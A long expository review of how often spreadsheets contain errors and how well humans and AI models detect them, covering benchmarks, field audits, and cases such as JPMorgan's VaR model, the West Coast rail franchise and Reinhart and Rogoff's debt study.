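A reviewer who calls every cell wrong detects 100% of the errors. The human averages above don't measure how often people flagged correct cells, but such false alarms were a serious problem for some AI models. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) gave models the financial statements of large American companies and asked whether the numbers were consistent. Of the 105 sets of statements, 62 contained one planted error and 43 were clean.

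Seven of the 14 models flagged all 43 clean sets as wrong, and two more flagged 41. Their detection rates of 98% to 100% therefore don't show that they could tell faulty sets from clean ones. Panda examined the false alarms of one of these models, GPT-4.1, and found that in 39 of 41 cases it had done the arithmetic correctly but misinterpreted the figures. For example, it added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with the stated current assets of $35.0 billion. The totals differed because the statement did not list the company's other current assets.

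The prompt may have caused some of this, because it told the models to check a list of simplified relationships, which they may have taken to be exact. But an ordinary program had the same difficulty. Panda's first version checked 15 relationships, and it raised no false alarms and found 53% of the errors in a larger set. When he extended it to 30 relationships, it found all the errors but also flagged every clean statement.

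One model, Claude Sonnet 4, at first found all 62 errors with no false alarms, partly because the planted numbers looked odd. A statement otherwise in whole millions might contain a figure of $534.66 million, and the model sometimes pointed to the decimals. After Panda rounded the planted numbers, the model found 79% of the errors, again with no false alarms. Planting an error can leave clues that make it easier to find, and without the second test nobody would have known how much the first result overstated the model's ability.

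#### Large workbooks

*SpreadsheetBench 2* comes closer to the work of reviewing a real spreadsheet model. It includes 100 workbooks, averaging 21 sheets each, in which experts planted ten types of error. The instructions do not give the type or location of the errors. The best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, corrected 50% of the affected cells on average, but it fully repaired only 12% of the workbooks without changing anything else.

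Neither figure is a detection rate, because the models had to repair the errors as well as find them. They did worst on formulas that displayed an error code such as #REF!, which means that a reference no longer points to a valid cell. These errors are visible without a search, yet even the best model corrected only slightly more than 20% of the affected cells. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 87% of the cells affected by a wrong plus or minus sign. The low overall score must therefore reflect difficulty in repairing errors as well as in finding them.

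*SpreadsheetBench 2* used another AI tool to classify that model's failures. The most common causes were inspecting the workbook too little and choosing the wrong cells to change. People also often inspect too little, and more time or a second pass might help with this.

A reviewer also needs to understand what is in a workbook, and GDP.xlsx tests this skill. Garre and colleagues compared 20 configurations of AI models. Gemini 4 Argon got the top score, 38.3%, and the median was 19.3%. In 24 of the 70 tasks, the model had to work out which of several sources in the file was the right one. In 14, it had to notice that the request contained a wrong figure or that the file lacked the data to answer part of the question. A reviewer of a risk model needs both skills, for example to see that a formula uses last year's estimate when a newer one is on another sheet.

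The 38.3% score is not a detection rate, because the tasks do not ask the model to look for errors and the grading is strict. Each task has about 11 criteria, and a model that met each of them 92% of the time, independently, would pass only about 40% of attempts. The results also show how quickly older scores go out of date. Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that had done poorly at repairing workbooks in *SpreadsheetBench 2*.

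#### Reviewing with a checklist

AI reviewers have done best when given specific things to look for. Poeltl and colleagues used an AI judge to grade the workbooks that agents built for MBABench-2.0. The judge had a list of 109 criteria, such as whether formulas contain typed-in numbers. They tested it on pairs of workbooks, one that met a criterion and one where an expert had planted a violation. The judge missed 3.4% of the violations and raised a false alarm in 0.3% of the clean cases.

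Human experts graded 12 workbooks that agents had built. The judge missed 11.1% of the natural violations the experts found, over three times its miss rate for planted ones, and raised false alarms in 1.8% of the cases where the experts found none. Its detection rate of 89% was still much higher than the 56% that students achieved on natural errors.

But the two rates measure different things. The students had to find any error anywhere in the spreadsheet, while the judge answered a separate yes-or-no question about each criterion, and many criteria concern layout or ease of maintenance. Poeltl and colleagues did not use the judge to decide whether the final answers were right, because they could compare those with a known solution, which a company reviewing a new risk estimate does not have.

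*MBABench*, the earlier version, gave its judge a correct solution for comparison. In a small test, the judge caught all six errors planted in final calculations but missed both errors in absolute references, which should stay fixed when someone copies a formula. The judge also caught an agent adding up the wrong set of quarters, one place off. Comparing answers would have missed this mistake, because the figures were so similar that the result was still right. Catching it is useful because the same formula could give a wrong answer as soon as the inputs change.

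A checklist for AI risk models could include questions such as whether every probability lies between 0 and 1, whether the units match, and whether each input has a source. An AI reviewer could probably answer these with little effort and more reliably than one person could. But the checklist would be less useful for finding omissions, because someone who forgets a pathway to harm when building the model may also leave it off the checklist.

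Reviewers are most useful when they miss different errors, so having one AI model check another's work is also risky, because both may miss the same ones. Poeltl and colleagues found no sign that a judge favoured workbooks built by its own underlying model. But seven of their agents had misread the same question in the same way, and an AI reviewer that shared the misreading would approve the result. A person who knows what the calculation is for might catch the error, which gives companies a reason to use both human and AI reviewers. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors the two would find together.

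## Audits of spreadsheets in use

In a field audit, outsiders examine a spreadsheet that an organisation is using. This avoids the artificial conditions of the laboratory, but the auditors have no model solution to compare the spreadsheet with. They can report only the errors they find, and they have to decide for themselves what counts as an error.

Partly for this reason, the early audits disagreed widely. In his 2000 review, Panko put the share of spreadsheets with errors at 24% across 367 files, but at 91% for the 54 files in audits from 1997 onwards. Most of the older files came from a 1992 audit at HM Customs and Excise, the British tax authority, which found errors in 11% of 273 spreadsheets from small businesses. That figure included only errors large enough to require a further tax payment. Panko gives more weight to the later audits because he thinks the older methods missed most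 errors.

### The 94% figure

By 2005 Panko had added two more audits, and he averaged the seven most recent. The table shows them with the rates that Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009) list in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*.

| Audit | Files | Files with errors | Cell error rate | What the auditors reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks, 1995 | 1 | 100% | 1.2% | Errors from a three-person code inspection |
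| Coopers and Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | 91% | not given | Results wrong by at least 5% |
| KPMG, 1998 | 22 | 91% | not given | "Major" errors |
| Lukasik, 1998 | 2 | 100% | 2.2% | Errors from rebuilding the model in another language |
| Butler, 2000 | 7 | 86% | 0.4% | Errors that required more tax |
| Clermont and colleagues, 2002 | 3 | 100% | 3.0% | Irregularities that the developer agreed were errors |
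| Lawrence and Lee, 2004 | 30 | 100% | 6.9% | "Issues" with first drafts |
| Average, weighted by files | 88 | 94% | 5.2% | |

The 94% figure is 83 files out of 88, and the auditors did not all count the same thing. But the figure doesn't depend much on any one study. Without Lawrence and Lee's drafts, it would be 53 out of 58, or 91%.

The way these files were selected is a bigger problem. Commercial auditors examined 75 of the 88, presumably because somebody was willing to pay for a check. According to *Correctness is not enough* (2008), this could bias the figure in either direction, because people may send auditors the spreadsheets they suspect are wrong or the ones they find most useful, which colleagues have already looked at closely. The tax authority certainly selected its files. Its auditors first judged which spreadsheets were likely to contain significant errors and inspected only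 those in detail (Powell, Baker and Lawson, *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, 2008). If Butler's seven files from 2000 were selected this way, that might explain why 86% of them had errors, compared with only 11% in 1992.

The figure is also a poor measure of how serious the errors are. Panko and Ordway (2008) report in *Sarbanes-Oxley* that two heads of spreadsheet auditing practices independently suggested that about 5% of all spreadsheets contain what one of them called a "show stopper". Yet Coopers and Lybrand found that 91% of its files had a result off by 5% or more. Both could be right if a 5% error is rarely a show stopper, or if Coopers and Lybrand saw unusually bad files. *Do Spreadsheet Errors Lead to Bad Decisions?* cites a different review of a dozen studies, which put the average share of spreadsheets with errors at 46%.

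People tend to drop these qualifications when they repeat the number. *ExceLint* (2019), which presents a tool for finding formula errors, cites Panko for a 2015 study that found errors in "more than 95%" of spreadsheets. Panko's paper from about that time still gives 94%, based on audits from 1995 to the early 2000s.

### The 5.2% cell error rate

The evidence for the average cell error rate is weaker than the evidence for the 94%. The average comes from only five of the seven audits, covering 43 files, and 30 of those files were Lawrence and Lee's. They described the consulting firm Mercer's audits of project finance models, which had an average of 2,182 unique formulas each. Powell and colleagues point out in their 2008 review that Lawrence and Lee did not report an error rate. The 6.9% is the share of unique formulas about which the auditors raised an issue when they first saw the model.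 Lawrence and Lee did not define an issue or explain how many issues turned out to be errors, and the developers revised each model six times on average before it was complete.

Without this study, the average falls from 5.2% to 1.3%, and it rests on 13 spreadsheets.

Even the 1.3% average includes mistakes that did not make a number wrong. Clermont and colleagues found 1,832 faulty cells in their three workbooks, or 3.0% of the cells, but only 241 of these, or 0.4% of the cells, were quantitative errors. Using the lower figure for those three files would reduce the average for all 13 to about 0.7%. However, Clermont's team relied on auditing software, which misses many errors.

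Panko seems to have accepted at least part of the criticism. In 2005 he and Ordway gave 5.2% as the share of formulas with errors in real spreadsheets. His 2016 paper omits that figure and cites rates of 1.2%, 2.2% and 2.5% from Hicks and Lukasik. It still reports that 94% of files had errors, now based on 85 files, which still include Lawrence and Lee's 30 drafts.

### An audit of 50 workbooks

Powell, Baker and Lawson wanted an estimate based on a published method and an explicit definition of an error. They collected 50 workbooks from software companies' websites and from organisations including consulting companies, a bank, a college, an energy company and a state agency. They asked for important, complete spreadsheets that had been in use for some time. They left out very simple files and some with complex macros, which are small programs inside a workbook. The median workbook had five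 sheets and 1,294 formulas, and the largest had 63,731 formulas.

The auditors were business and engineering students or recent graduates who had used Excel for several years. After about ten hours of training, they followed an 11-step procedure. In outline, an auditor ran two auditing tools, wrote down what each sheet was for, and studied a map showing which formulas were copies of others, then checked the cells the tools had flagged and read the remaining formulas. Auditors also changed some inputs to see whether the results responded sensibly, but this found few errors because in many workbooks they could not tell which numbers were inputs and which were results.

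The audits relied heavily on human judgement. Spreadsheet Professional's automatic tests raised 62,719 flags, 90% of them on cells without an error, and missed 64% of the wrong cells that the auditors found. The senior researchers reviewed every audit and decided which errors to count.

The researchers counted errors under two definitions. The broad one included wrong results and some risky practices, mainly typing a number into a formula, while the strict one included only wrong results. They found it hard to tell the risky practices from the wrong results. For example, if a workbook listed inflation as 4% among its inputs but a formula used 3.5%, they counted this as a wrong result, although 3.5% might have been the correct rate.

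| | Broad definition | Wrong results only |
|---|---|---|
| Workbooks with at least one error | 47 of 50 (94%) | 43 of 50 (86%) |
| Separate errors | 483 | 281 |
| Cells affected | 4,855 | 2,353 |
| Share of all 270,722 formulas | 1.79% | 0.87% |
| Workbooks with a rate below 2% | 46% | 68% |
| Workbooks with a rate below 5% | 70% | 90% |
| Highest rate in one workbook | 28% | 17% |

The 94% in the first row matches Panko's figure only by coincidence, since four of those 47 workbooks contained only risky practices. Excluding those four lowers the figure to 86%, which still supports his main claim that most spreadsheets of any size contain an error.

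The variation between workbooks fits Panko's account less well. He and Ordway argue that everyone has a similar minimum error rate, which careful work reduces only modestly. Powell and colleagues conclude instead that errors depend on the situation and on the developer's skill. A single workbook contained 1,711 of the 4,855 wrong cells, more than a third, while the median for workbooks with errors was 41. The average of 1.79% is therefore a poor guide to the error rate in any particular file.

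#### The effect of copying

Some of this variation comes from how the studies count copied formulas. When a builder copies a wrong formula across 500 cells, Powell and colleagues count 500 wrong cells, whereas Panko counts one error. Copying also increases the total number of formulas they divide by, so their 0.87% rate isn't directly comparable with the laboratory rate of 1% to 5%.

The median workbook with errors had seven on the broad definition. The median workbook had 105 unique formulas according to one tool and 193 according to the other, which detected copies differently. Dividing seven by these counts gives an error rate of about 4% to 7% of unique formulas. Since 58% of the errors produced wrong results, the strict rate would be about 2% to 4%. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that spreadsheets in use may have about as many errors per unique formula as those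 that students build in a laboratory.

Estimates of the chance that a file contains an error should also use the number of unique formulas. *Correctness is not enough* describes a workbook with 144,378 formula cells but only 284 unique formulas. If 1% of unique formulas are wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^284, or 94%. Using all 144,378 cells would make an error practically certain, because the calculation would treat each formula as if someone had typed it separately.

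### How many errors the auditors missed

Panko replied that Powell and colleagues had not inspected the workbooks thoroughly enough. Their auditors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each, including the time to record errors, whereas the inspections he relies on took about one person-week each. He suggests this is why they found a strict rate of only 0.9%, while the slower audits found 1.2% to 2.5%.

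Powell and colleagues agree that they underestimated the error rate. They had no contact with the developers, so they accepted a suspicious formula unless they were confident it was wrong. Their paper on the procedure concludes that an effective audit takes five to ten hours, which is longer than most of their audits can have taken if the average was 3.25 hours.

The dispute is smaller than it looks. If the auditors found 60% of the errors, the average detection rate in experiments, the true strict rate would be about 1.5%. If they found only 37%, as people did in Anderson's harder test, it would be 2.4%. Both error rates are within the range Panko cites.

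He also notes that none of these audits measured its own detection rate, and suggests doing so by having two people inspect the same file separately and compare their lists. Suppose one finds ten errors, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second person found 40% of the first person's errors, so the eight errors that person found are probably about 40% of the total, which would be 20. Together they have found 14, so about six remain. Since reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the true number is probably higher.

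### What the errors do to the results

An auditor working without the developer can also report an error where there is none. Powell, Lawson and Baker tried to avoid this in a second study, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2007), by interviewing the developers. It came out before the journal articles on the first study. Five organisations each provided five volunteers, and each volunteer submitted one workbook and described its purpose. Two researchers audited each workbook separately and pooled their findings. They then went through every issue with the developer, who helped them decide whether it was an error, a poor practice or nothing wrong. They corrected each error and recorded how much the correction changed the most important number that depended on it.

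| Organisation | Issues | Errors | Errors that changed a number | Workbooks with errors | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (large company) | 79 | 17 | 8 | 4 of 5 | $110.5 million |
| 2 (large company) | 122 | 23 | 17 | 4 of 5 | $74.0 million |
| 3 (consulting company) | 60 | 7 | 4 | 5 of 5 | $4.9 million |
| 4 (college) | 115 | 70 | 41 | 3 of 5 | $13.4 million |
| 5 (small consulting company) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 | none |
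| Total | 381 | 117 | 70 | 16 of 25 | |

Only 31% of the issues were errors. If the same share of Lawrence and Lee's issues were errors, their 6.9% issue rate would imply an error rate of about 2%. That is a guess, because Mercer's auditors may have used a different standard for raising an issue, but it shows how far the number of issues can exceed the number of errors.

Sixteen of the 25 workbooks (64%) contained an error that the developer confirmed, and 11 (44%) contained one that changed a number. Both shares are well below 94%. Some of the difference must come from confirming each error, and some from ignoring most numbers typed into formulas. The volunteers also chose which workbook to submit, and few would have chosen their worst.

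Of the 117 errors, 47 had no effect on the results. Often a formula pointed to the wrong cell, but that cell happened to contain the same value as the right one.

Of the remaining 70 errors, four changed a number that had been zero, so no percentage exists for them. Forty-seven of the other 66 changed a number by less than 10%, 15 by between 10% and 100%, and four by more than 100%. The last four were in different workbooks, so about one workbook in six had an error that large. An AI developer with a risk estimate at half its threshold could not assume that the margin would cover every calculation error.

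The largest error changed a figure by over $110 million. The study measured changes in cells and did not follow the decisions people made with them, so it does not show how much money, if any, the company lost. The researchers also had to judge which cell to measure. They had expected each workbook to calculate a few key results, but many produced hundreds or thousands of final numbers with no indication of which mattered.

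The number of errors in a workbook was a poor guide to their size. One of the college's workbooks had 44 errors, more than a third of the total, but none changed a figure by more than $217,000. The workbook with the $110 million error had only seven errors.

Powell and colleagues suggest that developers concentrate on correcting the errors that affect important results, so the errors an auditor finds later tend to be minor. The interviews give this some support. Some developers already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but had seen that it gave the right answer. Others considered the result "close enough" or no longer used it. However, these are the developers' own judgements, and the researchers did not test whether the spreadsheets were accurate enough.

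### Quality and stakes

Powell and colleagues saw no sign that organisations took more care over spreadsheets with more at stake. One of the best workbooks scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice. An error might have given someone two shifts in a row, which staff would almost certainly have noticed. The workbooks that a major financial firm used to calculate tax liabilities measured in billions of dollars were extremely complex, hard to understand and prone to error.

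This was an impression rather than a measurement, and a survey of users by the same team gave some support to the opposite view. Complexity may explain the contrast, since taxes owed to many governments are harder to calculate correctly than a staff rota. The tax workbooks could therefore have more errors even if people took more care over them. Still, the fact that a lot depends on a risk model is not a good reason to assume it is accurate.

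Quality also varied within organisations. At the college, two workbooks had no errors while two others had 22 and 44. Developers most often cited time pressure when the researchers asked what had kept them from building better spreadsheets. They also mentioned inheriting or gradually extending an old file, and finding out late what the spreadsheet was for. Most had done no testing as such.

### The company with no errors

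The small consulting company in the last row of the table did much better than the others. The researchers raised only five issues across its five workbooks, and none was an error. Powell and colleagues call these workbooks "works of art" and credit highly educated staff and a culture that demanded excellence.

Croll (2008), who chaired the European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, examined this result in *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence*. He calculated that if a quarter of corporate spreadsheets are free of errors, the chance that five random ones from the same company are all clean is 0.25^5, or about 0.1%. He concluded that the company must have had a process for eliminating errors, probably repeated cell-by-cell testing by several people. He proposed a "Clean Sheet Test", in which an auditor picks five of an organisation's spreadsheets at random. If none has an error that affects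 the results, the organisation appears to have its spreadsheets under control.

Luck is a slightly more plausible explanation than Croll's figure implies, because he singled out this company after seeing the results. Nine of the 25 workbooks had no errors. If those nine had been distributed at random among the five organisations, the chance that some organisation would have had five of them is about 1.2%. That is still low, so the company probably was better than the others.

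The evidence is weaker by Croll's own test, which allows errors that don't affect the results. Fourteen workbooks met that standard, and the chance that some organisation would have had five of them by luck is almost one in five. The test also requires a random sample, which the company did not submit.

We also don't know how the company achieved its result. Powell and colleagues do not describe its testing, so Croll is inferring the repeated inspections from the belief that nothing else works. The result does show that people can produce workbooks in which two trained auditors find no errors. It would be more useful to know how much time this took and what the staff did differently.

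### Errors in the error research

The text of the 2007 study contains a misprint. After reporting 117 errors, it continues, "Of these 177, 47 had zero quantitative impact", which leaves 70. The correct number is 117, because 117 minus 47 is 70 and the errors listed for the 25 workbooks add up to 117.

Croll repeated the incorrect total of 177 in his text and added a new mistake, giving 79 instead of 70 for the errors that changed a number. The correct totals are both in the table he reproduced from the original study. He also wrote that 16 out of 20 spreadsheets is 75%, when it is 80%.

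Other papers contain similar slips. The paper on the auditing procedure puts the number of formulas in the largest workbook at 63,371 in one place and 63,731 in another. Panko's 2000 review gives a total of 367 files, but the audits it lists add up to 347. The list may be missing a 1993 audit by Cragg and King, which covered 20 files.

None of these mistakes changes a conclusion, and anyone could find most of them by adding up a column. But the people who made them study errors for a living, and the 177 remained after a second author read the paper closely. A reader who checks only whether a number sounds plausible would have no reason to question that figure.

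### Large collections of company spreadsheets

Fifty workbooks is a small sample, and companies seldom let outsiders see their files. For years, researchers relied mainly on EUSES, a collection gathered largely with search engines. They eventually got a better source after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and its emails became public with their attachments. Hermans and Murphy-Hill (2014) extracted more than 15,000 spreadsheets from these emails for *Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails*. According to Panko's 2016 paper, 9,120 of the spreadsheets contained formulas, with over 20 million formula cells in total.

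Hermans and Murphy-Hill found that 24% of the spreadsheets with formulas contained an Excel error code, such as #REF! or #DIV/0!. This figure measures something different from the 86% and the 94%, so it doesn't contradict them. A formula that adds up the wrong column gives an ordinary-looking number rather than an error code. An error code may also be harmless, for example if a formula depends on data that nobody has entered yet.

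A program can count error codes in thousands of files, but it can't determine which of the other formulas are wrong. *ExceLint* gives an example from another collection, a spreadsheet in which one formula adds up four weeks of figures and the five below it leave out the fourth week. The first formula seems to be correct and the other five wrong. Software can detect that the first differs from its neighbours, but someone who understands what the totals are for has to decide which are wrong. Collections such as Enron's therefore show how large real spreadsheets are, but they don't provide a cell error rate.

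### What an audit of the file cannot see

All of these audits start from the finished file, and some errors, most clearly wrong inputs, leave no sign there. In the audit of 50 workbooks, most did not document where their numbers came from, so the auditors had no practical way to check them, and Powell and colleagues think even the original developers would have struggled. The low count of data errors in that audit, six of 483, therefore does not show that input errors are rare. For an AI risk model that depends on experts' estimates, an auditor could confirm every formula and still not know whether the result was close to the truth.

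The audits also could not detect formulation errors, which Powell and colleagues suspect may be among the most consequential. Interviewing the developers did not solve this, because the researchers asked about particular formulas, and a developer who has misunderstood the problem will defend a formula that fits his misunderstanding.

This may explain why most developers in the interviews quickly recognized an error once the researchers pointed it out, and why the cause rarely seemed to be a lack of knowledge. In Aurigemma and Panko's experiment, by contrast, most natural errors came from a wrong plan rather than a slip. The students who built those spreadsheets may have understood the task less well than the developers understood their own work. But audits without a known solution probably also exaggerate the share of errors that are simple slips.

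An audit of a spreadsheet file cannot reveal misuse, such as sorting a correct spreadsheet wrongly or opening an old version. Powell and colleagues believe researchers would have to watch people use their spreadsheets for months or years to find out how often this happens.

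## Cases and interviews on errors that reached decisions

An audit can show how much an error changed a number, but not whether anyone would have decided differently without it. Learning that requires cases in which investigators traced an error through to a decision, or accounts from the people who made the decisions.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

The closest parallel to an AI developer's risk threshold comes from JPMorgan Chase, which lost $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The traders worked in the bank's Chief Investment Office, whose main job was to invest spare deposits safely. The bank limited the office's value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio could lose over a fixed period at a given level of confidence. If the one-day VaR at 95% confidence is $100 million, the portfolio is expected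 to lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty.

In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its own value-at-risk (VaR) limit four days in a row and also exceeded the higher limit for the whole bank. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014) recounts that the office switched to a new VaR model on January 30, and its VaR immediately appeared to fall by half. The derivatives portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion during the first quarter.

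The new model contained a mistake in its formula for measuring changes in a rate. According to Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, the formula divided each change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. Suppose a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. The change of 0.2 is 9.5% of the average, 2.1, but 4.8% of the sum, 4.2. Because the sum is always twice the average, the formula halved every change. VaR depends on how much rates typically move, so the portfolio looked safer than it was.

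The bank's internal task force could not tell whether this mistake affected every instrument, and it thought that changes in correlations would have offset part of the effect. It therefore did not attribute the whole fall in VaR to the mistake. The office considered the old model too conservative and expected the new one to give lower figures, so a large fall in VaR gave no one there a reason to suspect an error.

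The bank required a separate group to review new models. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the task force's account of how that group reviewed this one. The model ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to another. On January 23 the trader who supervised the model's builder told him to "keep the pressure on" the reviewers. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers worked faster as a result, and thought they might also have become more willing to overlook operational flaws. The reviewers could see that the process was fragile, but they approved the model without finding the wrong divisor.

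Forensic Legibility also criticizes the bank for letting the office propose a new way of measuring its own compliance. The reviewers asked whether the method was defensible but gave too little weight to who would benefit from it. An AI company that estimates the risk of its own model has a similar conflict of interest, although we know little about how independent its internal reviewers are.

The bank found the error only after the losses drew attention to the model. Newspapers reported the trades on April 6. On May 10 the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, acknowledged that the new model was inadequate. The bank returned to the old one, and its task force published the details in early 2013.

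Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) notes that the bank, in its report, put only part of the blame on the spreadsheet, which seems right. The traders and their managers also disregarded several other risk measures that quarter. They stopped trading on March 23 because they had breached a different limit, which capped how much the portfolio's value would change if credit spreads widened by a tenth. With a correct VaR, the office might have had to shrink its portfolio in February, or might have asked for a higher limit. The failed trading strategy lost $6.2 billion, and nobody knows how much of that a correct formula would have prevented.

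### The West Coast rail franchise

In August 2012 the UK's Department for Transport announced that it would award the West Coast rail franchise to FirstGroup instead of Virgin, which was running the trains. Bidders for a franchise promise payments to the government over many years, so an optimistic bidder can win and then give up the franchise if the economy does worse than expected. The department could guard against this by requiring the winner's owners to commit a loan, which would be larger for a riskier bid.

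The department's guidance said the department would set the loan's size using a financial model with 500 economic scenarios. The loan had to be large enough that the franchise would default in at most 22 of them (4.4%). The Laidlaw Inquiry, led by a non-executive member of the department's board, found two main faults in how officials used this model.

First, the model converted its inputs to 2010 prices and gave its results in those prices, but officials read the results as the actual sums the bidders would need in future years. The inquiry found that this understated the loans by nearly 50%. Taken literally, this means the correct loans were almost twice as large. But inflation of 3% a year would raise prices by only about 60% between 2010 and the planned end of the franchise in 2026, so the inquiry may have meant that the correct loans were about one and a half times as large. In one of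 its formal findings, the inquiry described the error backwards, saying that officials read the results as real when they were nominal.

Second, the department used two different estimates of how strongly revenue responds to economic growth. The model assumed that a 1% fall in GDP would reduce revenue by about 1.4%, but the guidance told bidders that the department would use 1.8% when adjusting their forecasts for risk. With the higher figure in the model, some loans would have been two to three times as large, and bids with the loans the department actually requested might have defaulted in about 30% of scenarios instead of 4.4%. The inquiry objected to the inconsistency rather than to the lower figure, which may have been the better estimate because it came from a newer edition of the industry's forecasting handbook.

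These faults mattered less than one might expect, because the committee set the loans using its own judgement of how much capital each bidder needed, rather than the model. It asked for £190 million from FirstGroup and £40 million from Virgin, breaking the department's published rules and treating the bidders inconsistently. Officials then falsely told the minister in writing that they had calculated FirstGroup's loan to keep the chance of default at 4.4%.

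Several outside organisations came close to finding the problems. Atkins, the department's technical adviser, raised concerns at least three times about how the department tested bidders' finances and set the loans, but the department had not asked Atkins to check the loan calculation. The accounting firm Grant Thornton repeatedly asked for instructions on designing stress tests and never received any of substance. The department's outside lawyers warned officials about the committee's decision within days, then stopped because they believed the matter was closed. Virgin sent the department a consultant's critique, and an official gave it a "high level review" that found no significant new issues.

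Staff told the inquiry that the department had reviewed the model internally, but the inquiry found no record of an audit. The department also kept the model from bidders, because senior officials knew that its structure and assumptions were open to challenge. As a result, the bidders, who had the strongest motive to find mistakes, could not look for them. The department had allowed about eight months for the procurement, much less than for earlier complex ones, and the inquiry concluded that finishing on time took priority over quality.

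Virgin then went to court, and officials found the errors while preparing the department's defence. The department cancelled the competition in October. *DfT's reputation damaged by a calamitous West Coast story* (Forster, 2012) reports that it agreed to reimburse all four bidders and gave Virgin a two-year extension. Out-Law News reported an estimated cost of £40 million for the reimbursement. We don't know whether the wrong company won, because the inquiry did not examine what would have happened without the errors. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) also declined to say how large the loan should have been. It blamed unclear responsibilities, stretched resources and inadequate quality assurance.

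#### The Macpherson review

The cancellation prompted the Treasury to review how other departments checked their models. Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, led the review and published the results in March 2013. Departments identified more than 500 business-critical models, and the review found that the quality of checking varied widely within and between departments.

The review recommended that each of these models have a single senior owner. Officials who use a model's results to ask for a decision should summarise how it was checked, and the owner should confirm that users understand its limitations. In the West Coast case, a rule like this might have forced someone to tell the minister that there was no record of an audit. The review also recommended that each department confirm every year that it has a suitable system for checking such models. The government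 later turned these recommendations into detailed guidance. The review examined how departments checked their models and did not count the errors in them, so it gives no error rate to compare with the audits.

### Reinhart and Rogoff's debt study

*Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, compared economic growth in 20 advanced economies at different levels of government debt. They reported that average growth was −0.1% a year when debt was above 90% of GDP, compared with about 3% or more at lower levels. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the study when arguing for deficit cuts.

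Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a course and could not. In 2013 Reinhart sent him the working spreadsheet, and he saw that a formula averaged rows 30 to 44 although the data continued to row 49. The formula left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark, the first five countries in alphabetical order. With his professors Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, Herndon recalculated average growth above the 90% level as 2.2%.

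The spreadsheet error accounts for only about 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points between the two results. Of the five countries it left out, only Belgium had any high-debt years in the data Reinhart and Rogoff used. Adding Belgium raises the average from −0.1% for seven countries to about 0.3% for eight.

Two choices of method account for most of the remaining difference. One was to leave out several years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, when these countries had high debt and generally respectable growth. The other was to give each country equal weight, however many years of high debt it had, so New Zealand's single remaining year, with growth of −7.6%, counted as much as Britain's 19 years, which averaged 2.4%.

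Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the formula was wrong but defended their other choices. They said they were still assembling the early data when they wrote the paper, and that equal weights stop one country with a long period of high debt from dominating the average. Both sides have a point about weights. Nineteen consecutive years in one country are not 19 independent observations, but one year is little evidence about New Zealand. A spreadsheet reviewer could have corrected the row range in a minute but could not have settled this disagreement, and the paper would still have reported far lower growth when debt was above 90% of GDP.

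Anyone who opened the formula could see the error, but the working file was not public and the published paper did not show it. The error went undiscovered for three years after publication. It probably did not change any government's policy, because the politicians who cited the study had other reasons for wanting lower deficits, and the conclusion they cited did not depend on Belgium's data.

### England's missing COVID-19 cases

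A spreadsheet can also affect people directly, without anyone making a decision based on its results. In autumn 2020 Public Health England used Excel files in an old format to pass positive COVID-19 test results from laboratories to its central database. That format allows only 65,536 rows, and each result took up several. When a file was full, the process left out further cases without warning.

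Between September 25 and October 2, the agency missed 15,841 cases. These people had received their results, but contact tracers did not know about them and could not promptly warn those they might have infected. The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber compared areas that had more missing cases with similar areas that had fewer, and estimated that the delay led to more than 125,000 additional infections and 1,500 deaths. Their estimate assumes the areas would otherwise have followed similar paths, so the true numbers could be quite different.

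Comparing the number of records sent with the number received would have revealed the problem on the first day. Checking every cell would have found nothing, because no formula was wrong.

### What executives and analysts reported

Most organisations never publish an inquiry into their spreadsheets. Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005) interviewed executives, senior managers and analysts to find out what happens in such organisations, and reported the results in *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*. They excluded ten people, mostly because a colleague from the same group had also taken part, and analysed the remaining 45 interviews: 13 from government, 19 from non-profit organisations and 13 from companies. *Do Spreadsheet Errors Lead to Bad Decisions?* is a later account of the same interviews.

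All but one of the 45 interviewees had encountered spreadsheet errors. They most often mentioned inaccurate data (76%), followed by errors inherited from an older spreadsheet (49%). A third mentioned errors in modelling the situation, and 27% had seen people misinterpret a result. One large non-profit had used a faulty worksheet for several years, affecting contracts worth about $10 million. Most interviewees could recall an error that led directly to a loss or a bad decision.

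They disagreed about how much this mattered. Of the 44 whose answers were clear enough to classify, 25 considered errors a significant threat to decisions. Nine did not use spreadsheets very directly in decisions. The other ten did, but were not particularly concerned.

The checks they described were mostly informal.

| Method | Share who used it |
|---|---|
| "Gut check" of the final figures | 96% |
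| Review by the developer | 86% |
| Review by someone else | 73% |
| Calculating a total in two ways | 60% |
| Review by several other people | 45% |
| Documentation | 42% |
| Test cases | 13% |
| Auditing software | 7% |

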